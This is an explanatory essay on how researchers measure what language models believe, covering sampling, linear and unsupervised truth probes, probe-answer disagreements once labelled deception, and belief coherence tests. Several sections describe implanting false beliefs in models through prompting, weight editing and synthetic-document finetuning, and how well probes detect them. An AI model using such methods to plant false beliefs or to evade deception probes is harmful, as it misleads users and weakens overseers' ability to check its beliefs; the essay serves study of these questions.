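When a company hides a model's answer probabilities, one can estimate them roughly by asking the same question many times. A model that gives some other answer 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of giving its usual answer 30 times in a row. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that repeatedly decodes a model's activations into words and counts how often a given answer appears.

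Stated confidence depends on what a model has learned about the language of belief. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence can be true but nobody can sensibly assert it. The models mostly rejected these sentences as assertions, but accepted them far more often when the speaker was only reading them aloud.

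However, the models' judgements did not seem to come from reasoning about a speaker's beliefs. Zheng and colleagues asked the models what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and separately what state of mind a given sentence implied, and the answers did not match. In their written reasoning, the models mostly applied a known rule about Moore's paradox, and some mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. A model can evidently use the word "believe" correctly because it has read about belief, so an answer that begins "I believe" is weak evidence of what the model believes.

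People's actions help show which of two contradictory statements they believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model in an ordinary conversation produces only more text, so it is unclear which statement reflects its belief. A model that controls an oven would provide better evidence, because its actions could be compared with its statements.

### How a truth probe works

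A probe bypasses the model's answer and looks for signs of truth in its activations. Researchers usually build one as follows.

1. They collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. They run each statement through the model and save the activations from one layer, often at the last token, where the network has processed the whole sentence.
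3. They fit the probe. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, s, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). Fitting chooses weights that give true statements a high probability and false ones a low probability.
4. They check the probe on statements about other subjects.
5. They apply it to the claim of interest. If "Cakes should bake at 450°F" gives a total of 2, the probe's reading is 0.88.

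The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it get higher readings. A simpler method finds a direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true statements.

A probe with only two classes has to label every statement true or false, even if the model has no view about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tests 16 models and compares such probes with ones that have a third class, "neither". The two-class probes were less accurate and worked less well on new kinds of statement, even with an added procedure for abstaining.

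Contrast-Consistent Search, another method, needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, gives them the readings p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The expression on the left is zero when the readings sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The one on the right keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. It also pushes the readings to extremes, since it equals 0.16 for readings of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. This kind of probe might therefore show which of two statements a model favours, but not how strongly.

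### What else a probe might find

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both kinds of probe, those trained with labels and those trained without. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) report in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that these probes failed on negated statements, even when their training data included some. A probe that detects truth should give "The earth does not orbit the sun" a low score whenever it gives "The earth orbits the sun" a high one.

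Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency cannot distinguish truth from other properties. For example, every statement either is both true and widely believed or is not, so the probabilities of these two cases sum to one, as they do for truth and falsehood. A probe could therefore satisfy the consistency condition perfectly while detecting whether a statement is both true and widely believed, rather than whether it is true.

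Labels do not remove the problem, because researchers can only label statements they are sure of, and textbooks and encyclopedias repeat most of these. A probe that detects whether reference works state something could score as well as one that detects whether it is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

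Some evidence suggests that truth probes detect more than whether somebody accepts a claim. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a separate probe distinguished false claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false even by that era's standards. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's. According to the same paper, however, truth probes may still track how coherent or likely a statement is.

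Context causes a different problem. Schouten and colleagues measured how much a relevant premise changed a probe's reading for a conclusion. For example, the premise "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" bears on whether the city's shortest day is in December or June. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, neither of which should have affected the reading.

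In Llama 2 7B, when a probe had been trained on statements without context, these replacements often moved its reading about as far as the real premise had. Probes trained on statements with premises did better, but irrelevant text still moved their readings about 0.4 to 0.8 times as far as the real premise did.

When irrelevant text changes a probe's reading, it is hard to tell whether the probe is inaccurate or the model's own estimate has changed. An irrelevant bank balance changed GPT-4o's answer about the height of Mount Bartle Frere, with no probe involved. If the model's estimate of a claim shifts in this way, an accurate probe's reading should shift too, and the model may have no fixed degree of belief to measure.

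### When a probe and an answer disagree

A probe sometimes rates a statement as false when the model's answer treats it as true. Some researchers have compared this to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that interpretation on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with three sets of questions. They divided the disagreements according to how confident the probe and the answer were:

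- In confabulation, the model answers confidently and wrongly while the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- In what earlier work called deception, the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong.

Deception in this sense was common in only one of the three sets, and the probes also made many errors there. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. GPT-J answered 84.1% of science questions correctly and its probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each contained information the other lacked.

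The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When GPT-2 XL was finetuned on such examples, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three sets. A disagreement can therefore mean that the probe has learned the task better, so disagreement alone doesn't reveal a hidden belief. These models are small and old, and a newer model trained to give particular answers might show more confident disagreement.

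### A network that separates true from false

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* uses the small, simple transformer described earlier to show how a truth direction could arise. The network trained on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random, with no labels marking which were true. In that corpus, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that frequently appears with its subject.

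In the main experiment, 99% of sequences were truthful. The network memorised the pairs within about 1,000 training steps, but it then predicted the usual attribute almost as confidently after a false statement as after a true one. A probe could separate true contexts from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. The network's confidence after false statements fell at roughly the same time.

The mechanism compares the attribute that the network predicts with the one it reads. In a simplified version, every stored association has a strength of 1. Reading "France" adds 1 to the number for Paris, the predicted attribute, and subtracts 1 from the number for France. Reading "Paris" next reverses both changes. Reading "Rome" instead leaves them in place, adds 1 to the number for Italy and subtracts 1 from the number for Rome. These four changes form a vector of length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, compared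 with 0 for the true statement.

The network then rescales its activations to a fixed length. Little is left over after a true statement, so the prediction for the next fact takes up a larger share of the activations and becomes more confident. This rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true contexts from false ones.

This mechanism depends only on the text. If nine out of ten passages named Marseille as the capital of France, the network should learn to predict Marseille and treat "Paris" as the mismatch. A probe fitted to its activations would then detect agreement with the most common answer. The experiment cannot demonstrate this because the correct attribute was always also the most frequent.

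In a large model, the expected answer may depend on more than frequency. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models favored newspaper-style biographies over novel-style ones that appeared equally often, so a mechanism that tracks the expected answer would presumably also reflect source and style. A direct test would use a claim that most of the training text gets wrong, such as the claim that magnet therapy helps arthritis, which 66% of the relevant documents in Dolma support. Researchers could train a probe in OLMo on undisputed facts and see whether it classifies that claim as true or false.

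Llama 3 8B also has a truth direction, and it affects the model's answers. When researchers moved the activations towards the average for true statements, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after misleading sentences. Such a direction can form the way it did in the small network, but Llama's may have formed differently.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence in a measure they call belief depth. It has three parts:

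- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not mention it. For the cake claim, they asked for smart-oven code, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim when challenged. They told it that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
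- Internal similarity is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for facts it learned normally.

Researchers compared three ways of giving Llama a false belief. The first was a system prompt, chosen as the most convincing of 20. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights directly to replace one stored answer with another, in this case 350 with 450. The third was synthetic document finetuning.

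| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Mostly | Seldom | Mostly |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often gives it up | Poorly | Mostly |
| Standard truth probe accepts the claim | Mostly | Poorly | Mostly |
| Stricter probe fails to detect that it is false | Seldom | Seldom | Only for the most plausible claims |

Training on synthetic documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A simple yes or no to whether this model believes the claim would leave out part of the evidence.

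Letting Qwen3 32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering did not consistently reduce its belief in six false facts that researchers had planted in it. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but the model still settled on 450°F.

The standard probe was trained on ordinary facts. After synthetic document finetuning, it usually rated the false claim as true and the original fact as false, so its readings followed the model's training text rather than the world. A measure of the model's beliefs should behave this way, though it would be a failure in a truth detector. However, prompting had much the same effect on the probe, even though prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure. The probe evidently cannot distinguish a lasting belief from temporary acceptance of a prompt.

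For the stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and included another 20 facts without implanting them. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes recognised most of the false facts, but missed all five about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

A detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves a statement. One of these probes relied partly on signs of how normal a statement was, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often. Including implanted true facts should have controlled for some such differences, but probably not all.

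### Neighbouring facts

A belief normally comes with related beliefs. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test Qwen3 30B on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When the prompt contained misleading context, such as six other AI agents giving the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Perfect agreement between samples therefore did not show that the model would keep its answers when challenged.

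Their alternative, called Neighbor-Consistency Belief, also asks about related facts. If the model answers the main question correctly with frequency p, and its m neighbouring questions with frequencies p₁ to pₘ, the score is

p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly. It scores 0.9 if two neighbouring facts are at 0.9 each, but only 0.3 if one is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1.

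Xu and colleagues used this score to rank the facts that each model had answered with perfect consistency. Under a milder version of the social pressure, accuracy fell as follows.

| Model | Fall for the top 35% of facts | Fall for the bottom 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
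| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

The score counts only correct answers, so it measures knowledge as well as belief. A model that consistently believed cakes should be baked at 450°F would score zero. To measure a false belief, researchers would have to replace the correct answers with answers that follow from the false claim, as the tests of generality do.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) test whether a model's belief survives alongside its other views. A model might rate "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally highly, but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. For a belief P and each statement x that a probe does not classify as false, they apply a probe to "Given x, P". Stability is the share of these combinations in which the probe's reading for P stays above a threshold.

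Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more when users repeatedly challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities did.

Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text can shift a probe, so a low stability score could come from that sensitivity alone. The link with behaviour suggests that the score also measures something about the model, though a belief that any extra text can shift may be fragile in conversation for the same reason.

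### Do the probabilities add up?

If a model's answers express degrees of belief, they should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the cake claim and 0.5 to its negation. A bettor who used these probabilities as prices would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it is false, spending $1.20 to receive exactly $1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) counts a model's outputs as beliefs only if they avoid such guaranteed losses.

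Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a set of 517 uncertain claims, such as one about handedness and average IQ, each with a negation, a more specific version and a more general one. A claim should get a higher probability than its more specific version and a lower probability than its more general one. The table gives results for stated probabilities, averaged over five answers.

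| Model | Claim and negation miss 100% by more than 10 points | More specific claim rated lower | More general claim rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 63% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 59% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 60% | 73% |
| Gemma 7B | 66% | 45% | 52% |

Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed the averages. All of these models are now old. Freedman and Toni also counted it as an error when a model gave the same rating to a claim and a more specific version of it, so some of the errors may come from rounding to convenient numbers.

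Checking only that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one is a poor test, because a model that answered 50% to everything would always pass it, yet would fail every comparison between specific and general claims. A weaker test penalises only sums above one, but *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) notes that a model can pass it by giving both a conclusion and its negation a low probability. Two low probabilities can be coherent in that paper, where they concern whether some premises imply a conclusion, because premises can imply neither a conclusion nor its negation. But the cake claim is either true or false, so giving it and its negation 0.1 each would be just as incoherent as giving them 0.9 each.

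In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson tested more of the rules on small models. Like the models in their earlier experiment, these had learned from simulated authors who disagreed about a ranking. Betz and Richardson again measured degrees of belief by hiding the word for "taller" or "shorter".

The models satisfied the rule for negations from the start. This is less impressive than it sounds, because "taller" and "shorter" compete to fill the same gap, and the network's probabilities for all words must sum to one. The models did break rules that connect different questions. Their degrees of belief changed with the order of preceding sentences, and some models violated more than 15% of the constraints on chains of comparisons. (Those constraints are slightly stricter than probability theory requires.)

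Further training on the models' own output reduced most of these violations. At each of 300 steps, a model wrote texts starting from claims it strongly believed, then trained on the sentences it was most confident about. When Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted earlier beliefs, models that continued this process accepted it and adjusted related beliefs. Models that trained on the new statement alone also accepted it, but became highly incoherent. So a model can learn to assert a new claim without adjusting its other beliefs to fit.

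A person with coherent beliefs can still give conflicting answers when speaking for different characters. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing a model within one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether its probabilities should agree across roles. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. If so, two contradictory answers may only mean that the prompts brought out different views.

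### Three accounts of model belief

Philosophers disagree about what these methods measure. On one account, a belief is an internal representation that fits with others and guides behavior, which makes probes and interventions the most relevant evidence. When Schouten and colleagues moved Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise along a truth direction, the probe readings for conclusions changed as expected, by up to about 10 percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it combines statements. The incoherent probabilities are evidence against models having beliefs in this sense, but they aren't decisive, since people's probabilities are often incoherent too.

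Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing the belief predicts its behaviour well enough. This makes the question easier to test, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did so with 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in three areas. In one, a model read a patient's data and gave the probability of kidney disease, decided whether to order a test, and accepted or refused bets. The researchers then asked whether a single number per case, z, could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

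ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = a + b ln(z/(1 − z)),

where a and b can differ between questions but stay the same for every case. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of z, especially in capable models, so the poor results for older models on the uncertain claims may not apply to current ones.

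The prompt contained the evidence about each case, so these results concern beliefs that a model forms while reading, not those stored during training. Researchers could apply the same method to stored claims by asking about each one in 16 ways. Smolin and Wilder also found that z can change while a model reasons, so it can be useful to attribute a belief to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

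A third view is that a model has no beliefs and only reproduces what some speaker would say. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has defended a version of this view. It easily explains why answers change with persona, and why Joshi and colleagues' small models computed both the true and the false answer before giving the one that suited the writer. Levinstein and Herrmann object that a system can predict text and also have beliefs. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies. Similarly, a network trained only to predict words may do better if it keeps track of what is true, as the small network with the truth direction did.

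The 75% and 24% that GPT-3.5 gave to the two heights of Mount Bartle Frere, 1,611 and 1,622 metres, could be degrees of belief about the mountain or a forecast of what different writers would put in that sentence. Asking the model how far the summit stands above a camp at 1,000 metres would help to separate the two. Degrees of belief should carry over to the new question, giving 611 and 622 in the same proportions. Few documents contain that calculation, so if the percentages are a forecast of writers, there is no particular reason to expect the same split.
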